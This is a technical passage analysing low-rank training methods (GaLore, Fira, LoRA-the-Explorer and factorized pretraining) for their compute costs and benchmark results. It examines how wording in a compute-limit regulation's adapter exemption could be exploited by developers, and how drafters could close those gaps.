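GaLore's projections and decompositions add to the compute of ordinary training. Projecting a gradient and projecting the update back takes about 4mnr FLOP per step, regardless of batch size. Training on a batch of B tokens takes 6mnB, so the projections add a fraction 2r/(3B). With a rank of 1,024 and the 131,072-token batches that Zhao and colleagues used, that is 0.5%. A full SVD of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, but doing one every 200 steps adds only about 0.05%.

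A GaLore run uses slightly more compute than an ordinary run of the same length, and about one and a half times as much as a low-rank adapter run. Under a limit measured in FLOP, GaLore gives a developer no advantage unless an exemption covers it, and it can even be a disadvantage. In a test on a 130-million-weight model, Zhao and colleagues found that rank 128 with 80,000 steps gave a lower loss than rank 512 with 20,000 steps. They present this as a way to save memory by using more computation, but a developer close to a FLOP limit would rather save computation by using more memory.

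The SVD takes up a much larger share of training time than of arithmetic, because chips built for matrix multiplication do it slowly. Zhao and colleagues put the overhead at under 10%. But according to *GaLore 2*, one refresh of a 7-billion-weight model took up to 20 minutes. The run in that paper needed about 950 refreshes, which would have taken 13 days at 20 minutes each. The run's 256 chips would take about two and a half days to do the training arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. The team switched to an approximate, randomized SVD that was 15 times faster and, in their tests, no less accurate.

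### Training a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer card

GaLore became well known for fitting the training of a 7-billion-weight model into 22 GB, less than the 24 GB on an RTX 4090 gaming card. But Zhao and colleagues used 64 A100 data-center chips, rather than a gaming card, to train their model on 19.7 billion tokens.

By the 6-FLOP rule, that run took about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The RTX 4090 can do at most 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so even at full speed it would need 58 days. In *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) report that a carefully tuned program trained a 7-billion-weight model on the card at 2,700 tokens a second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 71% of that peak. At that speed, 19.7 billion tokens take 84 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, the program reached 4,300 tokens a second, which would shorten the run to 53 days.

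GaLore would take longer on the same card, because so little memory is left for data. The 22 GB figure holds only for batches of up to 500 tokens. At that size, with an update after every batch, the projections add 137% to the arithmetic of training, which would stretch the 84 days to about 200. If the program discards intermediate results and recomputes them, the batch can grow to 4,096 tokens. The projections then add 17%, for a total of about 98 days.

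A speed test by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that training with small batches is slow. With 256 tokens per batch, GaLore trained a 1-billion-weight model at 1,020 tokens a second, compared with 1,205 for 8-bit Adam. At GaLore's speed, training this model on 19.7 billion tokens would take 224 days, even though it is a seventh of the size.

The card could add up gradients over many small batches before each update, but it would have to store the running total. For a 7-billion-weight model, that total takes about 3.4 GB even in projected form, which would probably push memory use past 24 GB.

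Such a model can also fit on a small card without low-rank methods. Schultheis and Alistarh's program trains every weight with ordinary Adam and moves whatever doesn't fit on the card to the computer's main memory. It can train a 7-billion-weight model on a 16 GB gaming card. With four RTX 4090s it reached 10,900 tokens a second, enough to process 19.7 billion tokens in three weeks.

But 19.7 billion tokens is very little by current standards. At 2,700 tokens a second, a single card would take 176 years to process 15 trillion. Saving memory lets a developer start such a run on cheap hardware, but finishing it still takes a very long time or a great many cards. A FLOP limit is therefore still as hard to escape as before. A rule that covered only chips with large memories would be weaker, because a developer could connect many consumer cards, each holding a full copy of the model. Zhao and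 colleagues suggest this use and note that it needs much less communication between cards than splitting the model across them.

### From 20 billion tokens to 500 billion

In the original experiments, GaLore's results were close to those of ordinary training at five model sizes between 60 million and 7 billion weights. At the largest size, GaLore finished with a perplexity of 14.65 and 8-bit Adam with 14.61, but each method was run only once, without tuning. The duality paper found a clear gap between GaLore and full training in its own setup, at 200 million and 1.3 billion weights.

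*GaLore 2* reports a much larger test, which trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on 500 billion tokens with 256 H100 chips, using a rank of 1,024 and a refresh every 500 steps. The same model was also trained with 8-bit Adam for comparison. By the 6-FLOP rule, each run took about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. This is 25 times as much as the original 7-billion-weight run, but only about 3% of what it takes to train an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens.

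GaLore lagged slightly behind Adam for the first 150 billion tokens and led between about 200 and 380 billion. Adam then overtook it briefly, but the two finished with about the same loss and similar scores on tests of the finished models.

| Group of tests (average score) | GaLore | 8-bit Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and reasoning | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Commonsense | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 0.67 | 0.64 |
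| Truthfulness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Academic and professional exams | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The test scores are weak evidence that the models are equally good, because on many of the tests both did little better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, GaLore scored 0.25 and Adam 0.26. The tests on which both models clearly beat chance are more useful. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, both scored 0.49, and on a set of easy science questions GaLore scored 0.52 and Adam 0.54. Together with the loss curves, these results suggest that GaLore still works at 500 billion tokens, at least when the rank is a quarter of the full width.

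This appears to be the largest published GaLore run. Work in 2026 has concentrated on making the method faster. In *MoARa*, Kim and Kwak (2026) tested models from 300 million to 7 billion weights. They gave a higher rank to the matrices that projection harms most, and handled the gradient's size and direction separately. On a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, GaLore with these changes reached the final perplexity of standard GaLore in 37% fewer steps and 34% less time. Fewer steps mean less compute, so improvements like these let a developer train a better model under the same FLOP limit, as do improvements to ordinary training.

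### Fira: using the part that GaLore discards

GaLore computes the full gradient and then discards the part outside its chosen directions, which in the small example was the column (−0.48, 0.36). In *Fira*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted to use the discarded part without storing more optimizer state.

Adding the discarded part of the gradient back hardly helped. Adam rescales the gradient using its running averages, and it has none for the discarded part, so the update mixed rescaled numbers with raw ones. However, Chen and colleagues noticed that Adam rescales different weight matrices in roughly the same relative proportions whether it works on the full gradient or a projected one. Fira therefore measures how much Adam changed the size of each column of the projected gradient, and scales the same column of the discarded part by that factor. If Adam shrank the projected value from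 10.8 to 1.08, Fira would also shrink the discarded part to a tenth of its size and add the result, (−0.048, 0.036), to the update.

The discarded part of the gradient can grow suddenly and make the loss jump. Fira prevents this by limiting the growth in that part's overall size to 1% per step. This requires storing only one more number per weight matrix than GaLore does.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Fira outperformed GaLore at the same rank, and in a model with 7 billion weights it did so with one-eighth of GaLore's rank. The difference was greatest at very low ranks. In a small model with a full rank of 256, GaLore performed much worse at ranks of 4 and 16, while Fira stayed close to full-rank training.

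Only the optimizer state that Fira stores is low-rank. Each update can change W in every direction, so in legal terms Fira resembles an adapter even less than GaLore does.

### Why GaLore is not adapter training, and how it could become so

Researchers classify GaLore as an optimizer. Shivagunde and colleagues list GaLore and Fira as optimizers and ReLoRA as an adapter method. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) makes the same distinction between GaLore and LoRA. *CGaLore* (2026), which applies the method to speech recognition, notes that GaLore does not reduce the number of trainable parameters. An exemption for jobs that train a small set of added matrices on a fixed base would not cover GaLore, which meets no part of that definition.

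Read literally, an exemption for "low-rank updates" would cover a whole GaLore pretraining run that uses as much compute as ordinary training, because each GaLore update has a rank of at most r. It might not cover Fira, whose updates can have full rank. A drafter could instead limit the rank of the difference between a job's first and last weights. At a rank of 1,024 and a width of 4,096, a GaLore job could exceed any such limit after 800 steps. But a developer could stay within the limit by splitting the run into shorter jobs, so the authority would still have to check the whole chain of jobs.

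An exemption for adapters could also cover training equivalent to GaLore. The duality paper proves that GaLore is equivalent to a one-sided form of LoRA, in which the product PA is added to a frozen matrix W, P stays fixed, and only A is trained, starting from zero. If P holds the same directions that GaLore uses and Adam starts from the same state, W + PA takes exactly the same values at each step as W does under GaLore. Refreshing GaLore's directions corresponds to merging PA into W, choosing a new P and resetting A to zero, which is ReLoRA with one side of each adapter frozen. The equivalence needs a small adjustment if the optimizer also uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

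A developer could therefore train the same model with either program, but the records would show full-parameter training for one and a series of adapters for the other. Loeschcke and colleagues already use a version of the adapter form in LoQT, which sets each adapter's starting values from the gradient. They show that LoQT could fit a 13-billion-weight model on a 24 GB card.

Developers also have ordinary engineering reasons to prefer the adapter form. In the duality paper, rounding the frozen W to 8 bits cut the estimated memory for a 1.3-billion-weight model from 5.27 GB to 4.06 GB with almost no loss in quality. The program can also project the error before computing the gradient, so it forms the full gradient only at a refresh. If it uses the sum W + PA in the forward and backward passes, the compute for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 1,024 falls to about 83% of ordinary training.

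A cap on the trainable share would make this harder to exploit. If W has a width of 4,096, A has a quarter as many numbers as W at rank 1,024, and a cap of 1% would limit the rank to 40. GaLore did badly in Chen and colleagues' test at ranks of 1.6% and 6% of the full rank, so a run under such a cap would probably produce a noticeably worse model. Fira still works at very low ranks, but a developer could not present it as a low-rank adapter of this kind, because its updates also change W outside the directions in P.

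## LoRA-the-Explorer: many adapters trained in parallel

LoRA-the-Explorer (LTE) trains many adapters at the same time, rather than one after another as ReLoRA does. Each adapter trains on its own worker (a chip or a group of chips), and LTE periodically merges the average of the adapters into a shared base. *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed LTE as a way for many small machines with slow connections to train a model together from random weights, without a warm start. A developer could therefore split a pretraining run into small adapter jobs that run in parallel, possibly in different places.

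### The two loops

In ordinary distributed training, each worker computes a gradient on its share of the batch, and the workers average their gradients before every update. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) calls this impractical on hardware without fast connections. In LoRA-the-Explorer (LTE), each worker runs an inner loop of many steps without communicating with the others, and an outer loop combines the results.

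1. Give all N workers the same base weights W, and give each its own adapter BₙAₙ, with different random numbers in each Aₙ.
2. In the inner loop, each worker trains its adapter on its own data for T steps, while W stays fixed.
3. In the outer loop, collect the adapters and merge their average by replacing W with W + (s/N)(B₁A₁ + … + BₙAₙ), where s is a fixed scaling factor.
4. Send the new W to every worker, set each B to zero and return to step 2.

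No worker changes W during the inner loop, so each can hold a copy rounded to 4 bits while one machine keeps the precise version.

ReLoRA discards nearly all of the optimizer state at each merge, but LTE works better when each worker keeps its optimizer state and its matrix A. Huh and colleagues found that resetting either one slowed learning in a test with eight rank-16 adapters. The saved state can stay on the worker, so it adds no traffic, but it makes each job a visible continuation of the last. A developer who wanted every job to look like a fresh fine-tune would have to give up some quality.

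Like the original ReLoRA, LTE trains the embedding layer in full (the workers average it at each merge), so a strictly worded adapter exemption would not cover these jobs as they stand.

### Why several adapters can do what one cannot

A single adapter of rank r can change W by at most rank r. In Huh and colleagues' tests, a small image model trained from scratch with one rank-64 adapter per matrix did worse than one trained the ordinary way, and raising the rank to the full width of the matrix closed the gap. They also found that the effective rank of the gradients in ordinary training rose steadily after the first few passes over the data. GaLore's theory predicts the opposite, but only for simplified networks.

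Several adapters together can exceed the rank limit of a single adapter, because their ranks can add up, as they do over ReLoRA's successive merges. N adapters of rank r can change W by up to rank Nr in a single merge, whereas ReLoRA needs N merges to do the same.

If the workers merge after every step, LTE is equivalent to training one model with all N adapters attached, because each worker always has the others' latest updates. Merging less often reduces communication, but each worker then trains against outdated versions of the others' adapters, and the combined model diverges from the one that merging at every step would have produced.

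The adapters also have to learn different things. Huh and colleagues compared four rank-8 adapters during training and found that they did not converge on the same directions. The adapters stayed most distinct, and the model performed best, when each adapter started from different random values and was trained on different data.

### The original experiments were mostly on images

Huh and colleagues tested LTE mainly on image classifiers, specifically vision transformers with 23 to 307 million weights and MLP-Mixers with 9 to 60 million. They simulated the workers on shared chips rather than running them on separate machines with slow connections.

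The most detailed comparison used a 23-million-weight vision transformer and ImageNet100, a set of about 130,000 images in 100 classes.

| Workers | Rank | Steps between merges | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | full | – | 72.0% |
| 2 | 64 | 10 | 69.8% |
| 8 | 64 | 10 | 72.0% |
| 32 | 64 | 10 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 32 | 10 | 71.2% |
| 32 | 16 | 10 | 60.4% |
| 32 | 64 | 20 | 66.8% |
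| 32 | 64 | 100 | 61.0% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper lists one setting, 32 workers at rank 8, twice, with accuracies of 58.2% and 44.0%. But the drop at longer merging intervals is large. Merging every 100 steps left accuracy 11 points below that of ordinary training. Huh and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from these tests that the number of workers times the rank should exceed the model's largest dimension. Here that dimension is 1,536, and 32 workers at rank 64 give 2,048.

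On the full ImageNet-1K dataset of over 1.2 million images, LTE with 32 workers at rank 64 needed 420 passes over the data to reach 68% accuracy, 40% more than the 300 needed by ordinary training. LTE led for much of the run but fell behind near the end. At this rank and width, the adapters save only about 8% of the arithmetic per image, so the run would take nearly 30% more compute than ordinary training. In a model 4,096 wide, a rank-64 adapter saves about 30% of the arithmetic, but needing 40% more passes would cancel almost all of that saving.

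The language tests were much smaller. One used a 10.7-million-weight model trained on the works of Shakespeare, and the other used a 124-million-weight GPT-2 trained on simple children's stories. LTE did about as well as ordinary training in both, but the workers merged their adapters after every step, so these tests don't show how well LTE works when workers rarely exchange updates.

### Later tests on language models

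Since 2024, most work on training with little communication has built on DiLoCo, which has the same two loops but no adapters. Each worker trains all the weights for a few hundred steps, and a second optimizer then applies the average change to the shared model. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* notes that others have used the approach to train models with 10 billion weights.

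The same paper compared DiLoCo with a close relative of LTE on language models, using four workers that merged every 500 steps. With 200 million weights, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 18.00 and the parallel adapters reached 20.97. With 1.3 billion weights, the figures were 12.77 and 13.72. Parallel adapters can therefore train a language model with long gaps between merges, but the result is clearly worse than training without adapters and merging equally often.

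The paper also tests a version meant to keep the workers from duplicating one another's work. Each worker trains only one side of its adapter, and the frozen sides point in directions that don't overlap. The next table gives perplexities for the 200-million-weight model, with the number of workers times the rank always equal to 1,024.

| Method | 2 workers, rank 512 | 4 workers, rank 256 | 8 workers, rank 128 |
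|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (all weights) | 18.56 | 18.00 | 17.81 |
| Parallel adapters | 19.54 | 20.97 | 23.76 |
| One-sided adapters, no overlap | 19.66 | 19.81 | 20.32 |

Splitting the work among more, thinner adapters made the plain method much worse, even though the total rank stayed the same. Assigning the adapters separate directions prevented most of the damage. DiLoCo improved with more workers in this small test, although *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the loss of quality with more workers as the method's central limitation.

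*LoRDO* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) combines infrequent exchanges between workers with GaLore-style gradient projection. Each worker's own gradients proved too noisy for choosing good directions. Choosing them from the workers' average change stalls learning, because that change lies entirely within the current directions and the next choice returns the same ones. LoRDO avoids this by adding some of the full gradient to each update, so it changes every weight in every direction and is not adapter training.

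They trained a 720-million-weight model on four chips, with a rank of 256 out of 2,048 for the low-rank runs.

| Perplexity | Exchange every step | Exchange every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank training | 9.85 | 9.98 |
| Low-rank training | 10.34 | 10.41 |

Exchanging less often raised perplexity by about 0.1, and using low-rank updates raised it by more than 0.4. LoRDO sends about 25 times less data than full-rank training that exchanges at every step. Nearly all of that saving comes from the longer interval between exchanges, because the workers still send a full-size weight update each time. In a 16-million-weight model, rank-8 runs degraded much more than rank-128 runs as the interval grew, and some were at risk of diverging.

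These runs are all small. By the 6-FLOP rule, ordinary training of the 1.3-billion-weight model on the duality paper's 10 billion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/9,000 of the compute for training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. Their results suggest that a developer who only wants to spread a run over distant sites should train all the weights and synchronize rarely. Adapters make sense if memory is limited or if the law treats them more leniently.

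### The traffic between workers

With adapters, workers send less data in each exchange, in proportion to the share of weights being trained, and they exchange data less often. In ordinary training of an 8-billion-weight model stored at 2 bytes per weight, each worker sends a 16 GB gradient at every step. An adapter with 3% as many weights takes up 0.48 GB. If the worker sends it once every 300 steps, that averages 1.6 MB per step, or one ten-thousandth as much.

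Sending the combined update back to the workers takes more data, because the average of many different adapters can have full rank and so can't be sent as one small adapter. With 256 workers, sending each one the other 255 adapters would take 122 GB. Sending the merged base rounded to 4 bits, as Huh and colleagues suggest, would take 4 GB.

| GB per worker | Full gradient every step | All weights every 300 steps | 3% adapter every 300 steps |
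|---|---|---|---|
| Sent per exchange | 16 | 16 | 0.48 |
| Received per exchange | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Average per step, both ways | 32 | 0.107 | 0.015 |

The total saving is therefore about 2,100-fold. The interval accounts for a factor of 300, and the adapter and the rounding together account for a factor of only 7. A run that trains all the weights could also compress what it sends, which would narrow the difference further.

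The saving in Huh and colleagues' setup was far smaller. For ImageNet-1K, they estimated that 32 LTE workers would exchange 764 million numbers per step on average, compared with 1.26 billion for eight ordinary workers. Each adapter held about a third as many numbers as the model, and every worker sent its adapter to every other worker. An interval of 300 steps is also longer than any in their accuracy tests, though the duality paper's use of 500 steps shows that such intervals can work with somewhat worse results.

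### Counting jobs that run side by side

Suppose a developer trained the 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens this way, with rank-64 adapters (about 3% of a matrix 4,096 wide) and 4 million tokens per step. If the largest dimension is 16,384, the rule of thumb gives 256 workers. Merging every 300 steps divides the run into 12,500 rounds and 3.2 million jobs. Each job trains one adapter on 4.7 million tokens and takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, half as much as an everyday adapter job on 10 million tokens. On a single H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, the job would take less than seven minutes. The average traffic would be about 90 megabits a second, which a good office internet connection could handle.

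Nobody has shown that a run of this size and shape would produce a good model, and the duality paper's results with thin adapters suggest that it would lose quality. But a cap on compute per job would not stop it. A cap on the trainable share would work better, because a limit of 1% would force the rank down to about 20 and the number of workers up to about 800. Plain parallel adapters got much worse as the rank fell and the number of workers rose, although non-overlapping adapters might recover some of the loss.

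A rule based on cumulative compute would have to count every adapter merged into the weights in every round, whoever trained it. An inspector who traced the final weights back through only one job per round would find 12,500 jobs totaling 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the true total is 256 times larger, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Without such a rule, 256 companies could each train one adapter per round and each report a modest amount of fine-tuning.

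Running many adapter jobs on one base is not suspicious in itself. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system for training different adapters on different chips around a shared base, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) has an experimental feature that does something similar for reinforcement learning. These adapters stay separate, so there is no reason to add their compute together. Merging is also common. In *LoRAccord* (2026), several organizations fine-tune adapters on data they cannot share, and a trusted party merges the adapters once into a single adapter for all their tasks, with no training afterward. Even if 20 organizations each trained on 10 million tokens, training their adapters would add only 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to the count. In LTE, every merge produces the base for the next round of jobs, so the total keeps growing until it reaches the scale of pretraining.

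## Models built from low-rank factors from the start

ReLoRA, GaLore and LTE all keep a full-size weight matrix W and save resources in how they update it. Factorized pretraining, also called native low-rank pretraining, instead builds each layer from two thin matrices, B and A, and trains both throughout. The layer computes BAx, whereas a layer with an adapter computes Wx + BAx.

### The cost of a factorized layer

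For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank of 1,024 gives B and A 4,194,304 numbers each. Together they hold 8,388,608, half the 16,777,216 in W. An adapter of the same rank trains as many numbers, but every token and every error also has to pass through the frozen W.

| Millions, for one layer at rank 1,024 | Ordinary layer | Factorized layer | Frozen W plus adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
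| Weights stored | 16.8 | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| Weights trained | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Adam's averages | 33.6 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| FLOP per token in training | 100.7 | 50.3 | 117.4 |
| FLOP per token in later use | 33.6 | 16.8 | 33.6 (after merging) |

Factorization therefore halves the computation per token in training and in later use, while an adapter saves none once the owner has merged it. For a square matrix of width d, the two rank-r factors hold 2rd numbers instead of d², so they save computation at any rank below d/2. The feed-forward matrices in a language model are not square, and factorizing them saves more. In *CoLA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate that a whole Llama-style layer saves computation at ranks below 0.62d. At a rank of d/4, training takes about 40% of the usual compute.

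### Why plain factorization does badly

Training the low-rank factors B and A with an ordinary algorithm gives poor results. Zhao and colleagues, who developed GaLore, trained a factorized version of a 1-billion-weight model and got a perplexity of 142.5, compared with 15.56 for the full-rank version.

*SLTrain* (2024) attributes the weaker performance of these models to the limited capacity of low-rank matrices. Its evidence includes a test on a 60-million-weight model trained the ordinary way, in which replacing the weights with their closest rank-128 approximation raised the perplexity from 34 to more than 36,000. But this shows only that ordinary training doesn't produce low-rank matrices. A good low-rank model with different weights might still exist.

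Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that capacity was not the main problem. Their smallest factorized model (rank 128) reached a perplexity of 78.2, much better than their largest (rank 512). In *Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining via Low-Rank Riemannian Optimization*, Mo, Huang and Pan (2025) then trained factors of the same size as the largest model's on the same number of tokens and reached 15.19. The factors therefore had enough capacity for a good model, but the earlier training had not produced one.

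One difficulty is that many pairs of factors have the same product. Suppose W is a single number, 1, so the factors could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.01 to both factors changes the product by about 0.02 in the first case and about 0.10 in the second. A training algorithm that sets the size of the steps for B and A therefore does not directly control the size of the step for W.

### SLTrain, CoLA and LORO

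SLTrain adds a sparse matrix S, in which nearly all entries are zero, so that W = BA + S. It picks about 3% of the positions in S at random before training, then trains only the entries in those positions along with B and A. The 4,096-wide layer at rank 1,024 then has 8.9 million trained numbers, plus a list of positions. The scattered entries give W full rank with high probability. Choosing the positions carefully seems unnecessary. In the cut-down 60-million-weight model, training 3% of the entries brought the perplexity back to 52 with random positions and to 54 with the positions where the approximation was furthest off.

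SLTrain saves memory but not computation. Chips handle scattered entries inefficiently, so on every pass the program multiplies out BA, adds S, uses the resulting full matrix and discards it. This takes all the arithmetic of ordinary training plus an extra share of r/n, where n is the number of tokens in a pass. With a rank of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, the extra is about 6%. When used after training, a 7-billion-weight SLTrain model needed 36% less memory than an ordinary one but ran 11% slower. *LOST* (2025), a successor, puts the nonzero entries in a regular pattern that chips handle more efficiently.

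CoLA puts a nonlinear function between the factors, so the layer computes Bσ(Ax). Like plain factorization, it stores and trains only B and A. Liu and colleagues chose this design after finding that GPT-2's activations, the lists of numbers passed through the model, vary along far fewer directions than their length allows. Their 1-billion-weight model processed 1.86 times as many tokens per second as the ordinary model in training and 1.64 times as many in use. A variant that recomputes most intermediate results instead of storing them cut the training memory of a 7-billion-weight model from 85 GB to 27 GB and was still faster than ordinary training.

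The function between A and B also means that they can't be merged into one weight matrix. Suppose the rank is 1 and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. If Ax is 1 for some input x, the layer outputs B for x and zero for −x. A single matrix that outputs B for x would have to output −B for −x.

Mo and colleagues keep the layer as plain BA and change the training algorithm. Their method, LORO, treats the product BA as a point on the curved surface of all rank-r matrices. An ordinary gradient step would raise the matrix's rank and take it off this surface. LORO instead finds the direction along the surface that lowers the loss fastest, takes a step, and returns to the nearest rank-r matrix. It needs only the gradients of B and A, and never forms a full-size weight matrix or gradient.

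The exact update is slow, so LORO makes it once every 500 steps and uses a faster approximation in between. With 750 steps or more between exact updates, training tended to become unstable. LORO reduced the 1-billion-weight design to 609 million weights, and the smaller model trained 1.8 times as fast per token and ran two to four times as fast after training. In *ELAS*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) built on LORO instead of LOST or CoLA because LORO's finished models have no sparse matrix or extra function to slow them down.

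### Spectron: controlling the step

Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, trace the instability to the size of the changes in W. They measure each change by its spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. In one layer they tracked, the change in W at each step had a spectral norm 10 to 30 times larger in factorized training than in ordinary training, both using AdamW, a common version of Adam. Such large changes make the layer's output jump, which can make the loss spike or diverge. Factorized training with AdamW diverged at a learning rate of 0.01, and at 0.001 it worked but was slow.

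An earlier remedy, self-guided training, runs a full-size matrix alongside the factors for the first half of training and fades it out, which adds about 25% to the compute. Spectron, a method from Janson and colleagues, needs no full-size matrix.

1. Update a running average of the gradients for each factor.
2. Set all the singular values of each average to about 1, so that no direction dominates. An existing training algorithm called Muon already does this.
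3. Estimate the spectral norms of the two factors, σ_A and σ_B.
4. Multiply both results by η/(σ_A + σ_B + 1), where η is the learning rate, and subtract them from the factors.

The divisor comes from multiplying out the new factors. If A changes by ΔA and B by ΔB, the product changes by BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA. When ΔA and ΔB both have spectral norm ρ, with ρ below 1, the spectral norm of the product's change is at most ρ(σ_A + σ_B + 1). Step 4 sets this limit equal to η. In the example with single numbers and η = 0.01, each factor now moves by 0.0033 when the factors are 1 and 1, and by 0.0009 when they are 10 and 0.1. The product changes by 0.0067 in the first case and 0.0091 in the second, both within the limit of 0.01.

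Spectron adds less than 1% to the compute. On a 94-million-weight factorized model, Janson and colleagues compared its two main parts.

| Singular values set to 1 | Step divided by σ_A + σ_B + 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1,042 |
| no | yes | 24.01 |
| yes | no | 20.95 |
| yes | yes | 20.26 |

Either part prevents the failure on its own, and Muon alone provides most of the benefit. The method also helps when a full-size matrix is present. With a 134-million-weight base model, it lowered ReLoRA's perplexity from 26.06 to 22.70, so developers may give up less quality by pretraining with adapters as training algorithms improve.

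### Equal compute, fewer weights

Janson and colleagues trained ordinary models with 134, 500 and 780 million weights, and factorized versions with 94, 297 and 454 million. They set each rank to a quarter of the matrix's input width and gave both models in each pair the same compute. At the largest size, the two models finished with about the same loss on unseen text.

| | Ordinary model | Factorized model |
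|---|---|---|
| Weights | 780 million | 454 million |
| Training tokens | 9.1 billion | 15.6 billion |
| Training compute (6-FLOP rule) | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training time on eight H100 chips | 8.6 hours | 10.2 hours |

In this experiment, factorization reduced the compute per token but not the total compute for training, because the smaller model needed 72% more text to catch up. Training also took 19% longer, which Janson and colleagues attribute mainly to ordinary training having better-optimized software. The benefit comes after training, because the model has 42% fewer weights to store and run.

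Mo et al. and Liu et al. report a larger gain. Their 1-billion-weight models matched ordinary training on the same number of tokens with only about half the compute. However, they took their results for ordinary training from Zhao et al. Janson et al. trained their own ordinary models with Muon and tuned the learning rates, which makes their comparison more demanding and probably fairer.

The result also depends on a high rank. At the smallest size, the factorized model was slightly behind with a rank of a quarter of the width, with a loss of 3.084 against 3.070, but moved ahead at 0.4 of the width, with a loss of 3.028. In a separate test, cutting the rank to an eighth more than doubled perplexity, from 20.26 to 42.65. For a model with a width of 4,096, a quarter of the width is a rank of 1,024, while the median public adapter has a rank of 16. An exemption capped at a typical adapter rank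 would therefore be of little use to someone pretraining a factorized model.

### How far the scaling evidence goes

Janson and colleagues trained 39 factorized models, with 47 million to 1.5 billion weights, at four compute budgets from 2.2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.479. Earlier research found an exponent of 0.49 for ordinary models, so the best factorized model should become smaller relative to the best ordinary model as budgets grow.

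They predict from this difference that factorized models would take up to 50% less compute to run at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The prediction is shaky because it assumes that both formulas have the same constant, so that the best ordinary and factorized models would be the same size at one FLOP. Between the largest training compute they tested and 10²⁶ FLOP, the difference in exponents shrinks the factorized model relative to the ordinary one by only about 15%. The 0.011 gap between the exponents could also easily come from differences in data or method.

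The experiments show that factorized training improves predictably over the range tested. But even the 780-million-weight comparison used only about 1/17,000 of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. Janson and colleagues acknowledge that the method is untested at the scale of leading models. Equal loss also does not guarantee an equivalent model, since Shivagunde and colleagues found that low-rank methods reach different solutions from ordinary training even when perplexity is close.

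### Low-rank training with no base

Like LoRA, factorized pretraining trains low-rank matrices, but it does not start from an existing model, and no weights stay fixed. A rule that exempted "training of low-rank matrices" could therefore exempt an entire pretraining run, carried out openly as a single job with no merges. Limiting the exemption to additions to an existing, fixed model would avoid this.

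These models still have some full-size layers, which a strict reader might object to. In the 454-million-weight model, Janson and colleagues trained the embedding and output layers, about 98 million weights, in full. The objection is weaker for larger models, where these layers make up a smaller share of the weights, and a developer could try to factorize them too.

The term "low-rank matrix" is also hard to apply to these models. A 4,096 by 1,024 matrix B can have a rank of 1,024, the highest possible for its shape. Only the product BA has a low rank for its size, and a program can train a plain factorized model without ever computing that product. In SLTrain the complete matrix usually has full rank, and in CoLA no equivalent matrix exists. A rule based on the rank of W could therefore cover one design but not another with nearly the same number of trained weights.

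A cap on the trainable share of a model's weights works better, because training a factorized model updates all of its weights. The rule would have to measure the share against the weights the model actually has. If a developer could measure it against a hypothetical full-size version, the share would fall to about half at a rank of d/4, and to less at lower ranks.

Requiring a fixed base is not quite enough, because a developer could supply one made of zeros. With a frozen matrix of zeros beside each pair of factors, the layer computes 0x + BAx, which equals BAx. The run would technically count as adapter training on a fixed base, even though the base contributes nothing. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the base to be a working model from earlier training and counting that training's compute together with the adapter's.

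## Side-by-side tests against ordinary training

Papers that introduce a low-rank method usually report that it comes close to ordinary full-rank training. Weiss and colleagues (2025) and Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods, and both found that ReLoRA did worse than full-rank training and that the gap grew with model size. However, neither team gave ReLoRA a warm start, and other tests suggest that much of the gap comes from the training settings.

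### ReLoRA in very small models

Small language models tend to use few of the directions available to them, and Weiss and colleagues tested whether repeatedly merging adapters into the weights would help. They trained models of 11 and 66 million weights, each with ReLoRA and at full rank, on 41.9 billion tokens of English text. Each ReLoRA run used rank-16 adapters in ten stages.

The team tracked the training loss, the perplexity on a collection of texts from 546 sources, and the score on a grammar test called BLiMP. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "there was bound to be a fish escaping" and "there was unable to be a fish escaping". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

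In the smaller model, ReLoRA and ordinary training gave almost the same loss and perplexity. In the larger one, ReLoRA was clearly worse, more so in loss than in perplexity, and it fell further behind on grammar. The paper plots these scores throughout training but does not list the final values. The grammar gap is far too large to come from the choice of test sentences, but it could still partly reflect random variation in training, because the team ran each setup only once.

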